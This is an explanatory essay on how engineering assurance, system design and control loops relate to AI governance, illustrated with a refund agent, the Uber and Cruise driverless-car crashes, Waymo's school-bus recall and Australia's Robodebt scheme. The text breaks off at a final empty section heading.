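# How technical assurance, system architecture and control engineering relate to AI governance

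## What engineering does and what governance does

AI governance is how people with recognised authority set limits on an AI system, check whether it keeps to them, enforce them, hear challenges and assign responsibility for harm. Legislatures, regulators, courts and company boards take part. Engineers work on the same systems and often on the same limits. They gather evidence about how a system behaves (technical assurance), arrange its parts so that some actions are impossible (system architecture), and design it to correct its own behaviour while it runs (control engineering).

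Engineering and governance depend on each other. A law that caps the error rate of a welfare algorithm has little effect if nobody can measure the rate, and an engineer trying to keep the rate under a cap needs someone to set the cap. The two are easy to confuse because both produce rules, thresholds and logs, and some authors now use "governance" for software that blocks an AI system's actions while the system is running.

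### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent answer complaints and issue refunds. An ordinary refund program follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand, and anyone with access can read them. The agent works out its steps when the complaint arrives, from the goal, the conversation and the tools it has. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes this difference by saying that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". This changes what testing can do because, as Foster points out, there is no finished policy to inspect before deployment, only the system that will generate one.

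Technical assurance uses testing, auditing and argument to justify confidence that a system has a stated property. The shop's engineers might run the refund agent on 5,000 old complaints whose correct outcomes are known and count how often it pays someone who had no claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers of the most capable AI models now also write safety cases. The setting matters for the refund agent because a test on complaints about shoes is poor evidence of how it will handle complaints about plane tickets.

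*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses an old engineering distinction between verification, which means checking that the builders built the system right, and validation, which means checking that they built the right system. The agent could agree with the old staff decisions in all 5,000 cases and still treat customers badly if the old staff were too harsh. The paper gives a real example of a model that allocated care to high-risk patients. Its developers used each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had explicitly worried about bias. Kroll and colleagues consider good scores for fairness, robustness or alignment necessary but not sufficient, because the scores measure a component,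 and safety depends on how components, people and incentives interact.

System architecture is how a system's parts are arranged and connected, and it determines what the system can and cannot do. The shop can deny the agent access to the shop's bank account and have the agent send refund requests to a payment service instead. The service rejects any refund above €200 and any second refund on the same order, so the agent cannot pay out €5,000 even if a customer persuades it to try.

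The arrangement of parts can also cause harm when every part works. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of both catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the software should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it did so. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. More reliable parts would not have helped. The system lacked a constraint requiring the software to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. More generally, Leveson argues that an engineer can establish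 how reliable a valve is in isolation, but cannot meaningfully call it safe without knowing the plant around it.

Governance of the refund agent takes place outside the software. The shop's directors decide how many wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals they will tolerate. A consumer authority can demand the records. A customer whom the agent turns down can go to a person with the power to overrule it, and if the refusal was wrong, the company pays. In a paper otherwise about computer science, Foster likewise distinguishes an agent's capability to spend money from its authority to do so. Authority, he writes, belongs to the relationship between the agent and its principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts. The payment service enables the agent to pay up to €200, but whether it may pay €150 to a particular customer for a particular reason depends on what someone entitled to decide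 has allowed.

### The control loop

Control engineering is the design of systems that measure their own behaviour, compare it with a target and correct the difference. *Overview of the Field*, a survey chapter on the discipline, traces it to the governors that kept steam engines at a steady speed while loads and steam supply changed, and uses the thermostat as its simplest case. The thermostat measures the temperature of a building, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. The cycle of target, measurement, comparison and correction is a control loop, and the comparison in the middle is a subtraction:

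error = target − measurement

Suppose the shop's target for wrongful refunds is 1% of all refunds, and this week's measured rate is 3%. The error is 1 − 3 = −2 percentage points, and because it is negative, the controller tightens the approval rule. Under that rule, the agent may grant refunds of up to €100 on its own, and anything larger goes to a member of staff. The engineers have set the controller to move the limit by €20 for every percentage point of error, so it falls by €40, to €60. Next week the rate is 2%, the error is −1 and the limit falls to €40. The week after, the rate is 1.2% and the limit falls by another €4, to €36. At that limit the measured rate is 1%, so the error is zero and the limit stays the same.

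Designing such a controller takes skill. If the step were €100 per point instead of €20, the limit would swing up and down, and if it were €1, the shop would lose money for months. Delays make the design harder. According to *Overview of the Field*, a good thermostat switches the heating off slightly before the room reaches the setting, because the radiators are still warm. Wrongful refunds may be discovered three weeks late, and a controller that doesn't allow for the delay will keep tightening the limit after the problem has gone.

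Leveson, drawing on the cybernetician Ross Ashby, lists four things any controller needs: a goal, the ability to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out what state the system is in. The refund controller has all four, and it reduces the error.

The arithmetic gives no reason to choose a target of 1% over 3% or 0.1%. Ashby's list requires a goal, but any goal will do. If the rate fell to 0.5%, the error would be +0.5 and the same rule would *raise* the limit by €10, letting more wrongful refunds through. An engineer who takes 1% as a set point will build this rule, which will surprise a director who meant 1% as a ceiling. The target also concerns only one kind of mistake. At a limit of €36, far more customers with honest claims wait for a member of staff, and some are wrongly refused, but the formula has no term for these customers.

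The control loop also doesn't determine who does the measuring. Someone has to label refunds as wrongful, and the controller uses those labels without checking them. Leveson describes accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and got a signal that seemed to confirm it had moved but showed only that power had reached it. A shop's measurements can mislead in a similar way. If the manager of the staff who label refunds gets a bonus for a low rate of wrongful refunds, the rate may drop because the staff label fewer refunds as wrongful, and the controller will loosen the rule in response.

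Finally, the loop changes next week's approvals but does not repay the customer who lost €80 last week. Engineers could automate the repayment once somebody had decided that the shop owed it.

### Leveson's layers of control

Perhaps this draws the line between engineering and governance too early. The directors choose the refund controller's target, watch the results and revise the target, so they may be a controller too, with a slower loop around the fast one. The consumer authority may be a third controller.

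Leveson treats safety as a control problem at every level, with people and institutions among the controls. An accident happens when these controls fail to handle a broken component, an outside disturbance or a harmful interaction between parts. In its general form, her safety control structure has the legislature at the top, followed by regulators, together with industry associations, unions, insurers and courts; then company management; then project or operations managers; then human operators and automated controllers; and finally the physical process. One such hierarchy covers the system's development and another covers its operation. Each level constrains the one below through laws, regulations, company policy or work instructions, and gets measurements back through test reports, audits, incident reports, hearings and, when everything else has failed, accidents.

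The refund agent fits this structure easily. A legislature passes a consumer law, an authority turns it into rules on automated refunds, the directors adopt the 1% figure, the support manager writes the review procedure and the controller adjusts the limit. Weekly rates, audit findings and complaints go back up the chain.

The case for continuity between governance and control engineering is that the same vocabulary can then explain failures at every level. Leveson shows this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A rubber seal did not control the release of hot gas from a joint in the rocket, which was a failed constraint in the hardware. NASA also had data from earlier flights on gas leaking past the seals and eroding them, and engineers had warned about cold weather. The reviews before launch did not deal adequately with either, which was a failure of feedback in the organisation.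 Standards can take years to write or change, which Leveson's model treats as a time lag. When the technology moves quickly, the lower levels may have to add to the constraints from above or adapt them. *Control for Societal-scale Challenges* (Annaswamy, Johansson and Pappas, 2023) counts the political and social sciences among the areas into which control engineering has spread.

Leveson's method also works on AI. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) applied it to Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a set of coded legal rules, and a caseworker has the final say. The structure they mapped ran from the caseworker through the city's managers to the aldermen who approve such systems, then to the city council and national politicians. People could also complain to the ombudsman,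 the data protection authority and the civil courts. The researchers found an engineering fault in this structure. In its fundamental rights assessment, the city had to state what error metrics it had used to evaluate Avola, and it answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The control loop therefore lacked the measurement it needed to correct errors. De Troya and colleagues reason that the city could handle complaints one by one and never see a pattern, and that an ombudsman or a campaigning group would lack the evidence to go to court.

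### Where the targets come from

So the continuity is real, and anyone who designs a regulator would do well to ask Ashby's questions about it. But at the bottom of the structure, the level above sets the goal, and the engineer can take it as given. Higher up, people disagree about what the goal should be, and there is no further level whose answer everyone already accepts. For example, a city may have to choose between paying some people who are not entitled to benefits and refusing some who are. Better sensors would show the council how often each happens, but the council would still have to decide which is worse and explain why the people it refuses should accept its answer.

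In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that decisions about how much risk to accept for the sake of other goals "go beyond engineering". They call such questions trans-scientific, a term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg. Engineers can inform the answers but cannot supply them, because the questions are partly moral and political. The space shuttle shows how many of these decisions a single system can involve. It had more than 4,000 components in NASA's two most critical categories, which cover parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, in some cases only if a back-up also failed. At any time more than 3,000 waivers were in force, each allowing flight although a potential problem remained unresolved. A waiver is a decision to accept residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. An engineer can estimate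 that risk, but accepting it is a different kind of act, and it matters who signs the waiver and on whose behalf.

Organisations also pursue targets that differ from the ones they announce, whereas a thermostat has a single setting that anyone can see. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's managers said that safety came first, but they also gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of a space station module. Dulac and colleagues read the screensaver as a message that the construction schedule mattered more.

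Governance also differs from engineering in that the party under control can try to change the target. Leveson's diagram includes lobbying among the channels that carry feedback up to the legislature. A furnace has no influence over its thermostat's setting, but a company can argue for a cap of 3% instead of 1%. It may have good reasons, since it often knows most about what is feasible. Whether it should get its way depends on who else has a voice, who votes and who can appeal. Control theory doesn't cover any of this, so even a secret police with good informants meets all four of Ashby's conditions.

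Elections and appeals are feedback in a loose sense, as someone who sees governance as continuous with engineering can point out. *Overview of the Field* describes feedback in climates, ecologies and economies, and accepts that the ideas and tools of control apply there too, although its own subject is engineered systems. But describing an election as a feedback loop shows only that information flows back to the government, and doesn't explain why losing voters should accept the result.

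Even drawing the structure involves a choice of this kind. De Troya and colleagues ran their mapping workshops with municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society organisations. The municipal staff filled in the political bodies above them. The civil society staff added routes for complaint and asked who had taken part in the risk assessments. The ombudsman staff added least, and one of them observed that the meeting of citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The engineers' picture of who controls whom thus depended on whom they asked, though a study of eight participants in one city can't show how such groups behave in general. The authors end by asking who has a say in what gets documented.

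### Technical AI governance

The field of technical AI governance lies between engineering and governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines AI governance broadly, as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. It defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". This work can identify where intervention is needed, inform the choice between interventions, and provide the means to enforce a rule or comply with it. The paper sorts the work by capacity, such as assessing a system or verifying a claim about it, and by target, such as data, computing hardware or models. One of its examples is watermarking, which uses an invisible signal to mark content as AI-generated. Policymakers like the idea, but whether current methods can do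 what they want is an open technical question.

They exclude work that directly improves the performance, safety or robustness of an AI system, except where it supports governance. They also exclude governments' own use of AI and the use of AI to defend against harms from AI. By this standard, the shop's refund controller is not technical AI governance, because it only makes the agent behave better. A tool would qualify if it let the consumer authority confirm the 3% figure for itself without seeing customers' private messages, because someone outside the company could then hold the company to a rule.

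Reuel and colleagues warn against techno-solutionism, by which they mean relying solely on technical fixes for problems that are social and often about values. It can bypass democratic oversight and create new problems. For example, hardware that lets a government see who is training the largest models could also let it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. They write that solving every open problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance. A cryptographer can't settle, for instance, which countries get a seat when states negotiate over AI. Reuel and colleagues still expect technical progress to make governance more robust on balance.

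Kroll and colleagues are more critical of current AI safety work. They see much of it, including alignment, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and filters, as mostly technical in scope, and they think many of these methods end up shifting responsibility for safety onto front-line developers and users. That seems too harsh on the methods, which do reduce errors, and Kroll and colleagues grant that component-level properties are necessary. The criticism is stronger against a company that points to its filter when someone asks who is responsible. In the cases that follow, "relabelling" means presenting engineering work as governance while leaving authority, outside checking and responsibility unsettled.

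Four questions help to detect it: who may set the limit, what makes the system keep to it, who outside can check, and who can stop the system and must answer for harm. Engineers can enforce the refund agent's limit almost unaided, through the payment service and the controller. They can make outside checking possible by keeping records that an outsider can read and the shop cannot secretly edit, but they cannot give the outsider a right to see them. They can also build a switch that turns the agent off. The shop or a court has to settle whether the support manager may use it in the week before Christmas without asking the sales director, and who repays the customers if she leaves the agent running.

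## Driverless cars: the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

A driverless car is a control loop that steers and brakes to keep to a planned path. Two crashes in the United States left unusually detailed records of how such a loop can fail and what the people involved did. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco.

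### Detection and braking in Tempe

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order anyone to adopt them.

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo running Uber's driving software, was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). One Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. On that road surface, the car could brake from 44 mph to a standstill in 2.1 seconds, so it had enough time to stop before reaching her.

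| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
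| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and its class, since a vehicle in a lane, for example, usually stays in that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the recorded positions and started again. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving along the adjacent lane. Taken together, the positions measured by the sensors would have shown that she was heading into the car's lane.

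Uber's engineers had also not programmed the software to assume that pedestrians might cross outside crosswalks. The software could still have predicted such a crossing if it had tracked someone as a pedestrian for long enough, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software then held off braking for one second. The engineers had built in this pause, which they called action suppression, to keep the false alarms they expected from causing extreme manoeuvres. During the pause the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her that the pause had begun. When it ended, 0.2 seconds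 before impact, the car was designed to use all the permitted braking only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. It was too late to prevent the collision, so the car did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The pause probably did not decide the outcome, though it is the most startling part of the design. The software could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum of 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2 seconds left. Even if it had started braking at once, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph under those limits. The software had a better chance to change the outcome in the preceding four seconds, but it kept discarding her track.

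Uber later removed the pause and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed and to account for people crossing mid-road. In the company's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

Volvo had also equipped the car with a simpler safeguard, automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system turned it off whenever the software was driving. The two companies told NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and that the brake unit had no rule for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had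 an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Uber had gone onto public roads without solving the radar and braking conflicts, but by December 2018 it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which command should take priority.

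### Reliance on a human monitor

All of this left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status, but its records show no interaction at the time.

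The NTSB treated the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Studies of air traffic control, aviation crashes and industrial monitoring have all found this complacency, and people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. A human monitor therefore becomes a weaker safeguard as the system improves, so a company that depends on one also has to measure the monitor's attention.

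Uber could have monitored its operators through a camera in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of the operator in the 2018 crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retraining nine and dismissing nine. It therefore knew that phone use could keep operators from acting as a safeguard.

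Uber had also weakened a safeguard in autumn 2017 by cutting the number of employees in each car from two to one. Previously, one had watched the road while the other took notes. Uber gave both jobs to one person on the grounds that a new tablet had made note-taking easier, which let it run more cars. The operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people.

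### Safety management at Uber and oversight in Arizona

Most of these decisions were individually defensible. The pause relied on an alert operator, and the move to one operator relied on a simpler tablet. Nobody at Uber had the sole job of assessing the combined risk. The division that tested the cars had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. The division also failed to apply what its trainers knew to its software, which had no category for jaywalkers even though the trainers rehearsed encounters with them on a closed course, using motorised dummies.

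The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed the contributing causes as Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing the road, possibly while impaired by drugs.

An Arizona executive order of 2015 required only that someone, inside the test car or elsewhere, be able to direct it if necessary. On 1 March 2018 the governor issued a new order requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that they met certain conditions. The state had no process for checking these statements. Uber was exempt and filed nothing because it always had an operator inside, although this human monitor was the weak part of its arrangement.

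The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, had none for driving software. It invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Uber broke no federal standard by switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because no standard required that system.

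Pennsylvania issued guidance a few months after the Uber crash, partly in response to it. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the state asked each for more information before it agreed. The NTSB urged Arizona to require a risk plan and have experts review it. It also warned that nobody had compared the results of different states' rules. California, for example, required companies to report how often the software handed control to a human, and critics objected that a company could lower that number by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations.

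Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. In November 2019, the NTSB noted that any other company could still test in the state the way Uber had.

NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, so legal responsibility was left to prosecutors and courts. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Vasquez, who had been watching her phone, was the only person charged, although Uber had designed her job, removed the second operator from the car and failed to review the recordings.

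### Why the Cruise car moved again

In the San Francisco crash, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then it pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to a summary of Exponent's findings in Carrier Management (2024), the car failed to detect the woman's location and misjudged both its own position and which part of it had hit her. Fortune (2024) reported that the software classified the crash as a side collision and started to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers other people, but the software had misidentified the crash. With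 a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay still.

Cruise had remote staff who could assist its cars, so human monitoring had moved from the driver's seat to an office. Fortune reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote staff saw on the evening of the crash.

In November 2023, about five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would remain stationary after a collision of this kind.

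### What Cruise told the regulators

By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, on 24 October 2023. The DMV judged the cars unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of failing to disclose, at a meeting on the morning after the crash, that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

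The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated these dealings for Cruise and GM. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator of ride-hailing and driverless passenger services. The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, as did more than 100 employees, including some of those who briefed officials that day. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything, let it "speak for itself", and explain the dragging if officials asked.

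In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept the officials from seeing the video clearly and in full, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed. Quinn Emanuel could not determine which video the DMV had seen. The federal regulator, NHTSA, received a copy within hours of its meeting. The city's police, fire and transport agencies saw the full video without interruption and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Journalists got a version that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

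Cruise's leaders told everyone about the Nissan but left out what their own car did next. Quinn Emanuel's explanation is that they were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the initial collision. Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that the lawyers also described an adversarial attitude to regulators among Cruise's executives.

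This account leans towards Cruise on whether the company intended to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. It therefore relied on Cruise's records and its employees' memories when it found that Cruise did intend to disclose it. The legal scholar Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that GM was also a client and that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. On the central matter, though, the report damages those who paid for it, which makes it easier to believe.

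Cruise's financial penalties were all for incomplete or false reporting. In June 2024 the Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 settlement over Cruise's incomplete disclosures. In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty because Cruise had left the dragging out of required crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

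Those sums, about $2.1 million together, were small for a subsidiary of GM. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi business.

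### How the two failures differ

In Tempe, both the control design and the oversight were missing. The software could not track a person crossing a road, the back-up brake was off, nobody checked the human monitor, and the state had no procedure that would have revealed any of this. The simulations indicate that better engineering alone could have saved Herzberg, but nobody outside Uber could insist on it before the crash.

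Cruise's design was workable but had a serious fault, and the company operated under a permit that the DMV could withdraw. Its engineers corrected the fault in weeks, but the repair did not change what Cruise had told the DMV. In Leveson's control structure, a company's reports are among the regulator's sensors. Once the DMV believed that one of Cruise's reports was misleading, it had less reason to accept the company's other assurances, including those about the repair.

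Full disclosure might not have saved the permit. The DMV also cited safety, and if its officials had understood on 3 October that the car had dragged the pedestrian, they might have suspended Cruise three weeks earlier. But disclosure would have left Cruise with a technical problem that its engineers knew how to fix.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Federal powers over driverless cars still apply mainly after something has gone wrong. A 2021 order requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA, and a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall. On 23 January 2026, a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

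The states decide whether driverless cars may operate. California requires permits, and a law that took effect in July 2026 lets its police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless cars commercially.

Waymo's trouble with school buses tests how far a software fix satisfies a regulator. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 17 October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo had driven round a stopped bus, NHTSA opened the investigation recorded in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The cars often stopped but set off again too early. Waymo had designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, a rule that is sensible on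 its own but conflicts with the rule to wait while children get off. As Waymo explained in the filing quoted by *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car waiting for a bus could compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had updated the software in its whole fleet by 17 November, before it filed the recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo could fix them quickly because it owned them all and did not have to wait for customers to take them to a garage.

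Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the violations continued. By late January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23, some of them after the update, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. NTSB's preliminary findings on one Austin incident show why updating the driving software might not be enough. On 12 January a Waymo correctly stopped for a bus and sent its remote staff a question: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan, whom Waymo had added as a safeguard, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

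On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The inquiry is still open and NHTSA has made no finding.

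Neither NHTSA's figure nor Waymo's shows whether the update worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but that period is much longer than the few months between the faulty software release and the fix, and schools were by then watching for Waymos, so the update could still have reduced violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the inquiry, points out that the published filing also hides the total number of incidents. Waymo's figure counts incidents for which police issued a ticket, and the months since March include the summer holidays. A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. Waymo's safety chief has said that its cars handle thousands of such encounters a week, but the company holds those records, so NHTSA needs its data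 to judge whether the update worked.

Someone also has to decide whether the cars should run at school times while the inquiry continues. In the autumn of 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep them off the roads when pupils were travelling. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked in an email whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In January the district was still asking and said it was exploring legal action. Texas law has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. The district could film violations with its bus cameras and report them to the police, but it could not order Waymo to keep its cars off the roads at school times.

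## Welfare decisions: Robodebt and Amsterdam's fraud model

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government department used a simple automated calculation, with no machine learning, to demand that several hundred thousand people repay welfare benefits, some dating from 2010–11. The software behind the scheme, known as Robodebt, did what its designers wanted, but the scheme was unlawful. After the Uber and Cruise crashes, by contrast, nobody disputed what the cars should have done.

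### How averaging created debts

Australians on income support reported their fortnightly earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), and their benefit depended on that figure. The tax office held a yearly figure for the same people. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the federal body that investigates public sector corruption, describes how Robodebt combined the two. The software divided the yearly income evenly across the fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported. If the share was higher, DHS invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, DHS demanded part of the benefit back.

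This example uses illustrative rates in Australian dollars. A casual worker is employed by one employer all year but has no shifts in the first 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit of $600 each fortnight. In each of the other 13 fortnights, she earns $2,000 and claims no benefit. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 in a fortnight.

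Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which comes to $1,000 a fortnight when spread over 26 fortnights. The software therefore calculates what she should have received as follows:

entitlement = 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $175

She received $600 in each of 13 fortnights, so averaging makes her appear to have been overpaid by $425 each time, or $5,525 in total. She actually owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight for which she claimed. By the same averaging, she would have been entitled to $175 in each fortnight when she was working, but the scheme counted only overpayments and gave her no credit for benefits she never claimed.

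The method gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year, because the average equals their actual income. This seldom fits people on benefits, as an expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme explained in The Conversation. Many of them don't work standard full-time hours, and students' earnings follow an academic year that doesn't match the tax year. Accurate employment dates could reduce the error, but DHS often averaged over whatever period the employer had indicated, according to passages from the inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Accurate dates wouldn't have helped the casual worker, whose employer had her on its books all year. She would have had to find her old payslips, and if she didn't respond, DHS would have applied the average.

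### What officials knew about the law

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In its *Report* (2023), the commission made 57 recommendations and concluded that averaging "neither produced accurate results nor complied with" the legal rules for calculating income.

Before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The law journal LSJ reports that DSS told DHS throughout January and February 2015 that the law would have to change. On 20 February the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, signed a document that let the work go ahead but mentioned that legislation might be needed. Cabinet's budget committee received a proposal in March that mentioned neither averaging nor the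 legal obstacle, and approved it.

By the end of 2016, critics were calling the calculations inaccurate and possibly unlawful. DHS responded in January 2017 by pausing the scheme to fix problems with how recipients experienced it. It also hired the consultancy PwC to help with operational issues, but it kept the averaging method.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, then examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. Like California's DMV after the Cruise crash, the Ombudsman depended on information from the organisations under investigation. DSS supplied the 2014 advice together with newer advice. The Royal Commission found that the newer advice was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. DSS also falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal.

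According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging when individual recipients appealed. Those decisions helped the people who appealed, but DHS kept averaging other people's income. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful and the Federal Court ruled against it later that year.

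### The cost and who answered for it

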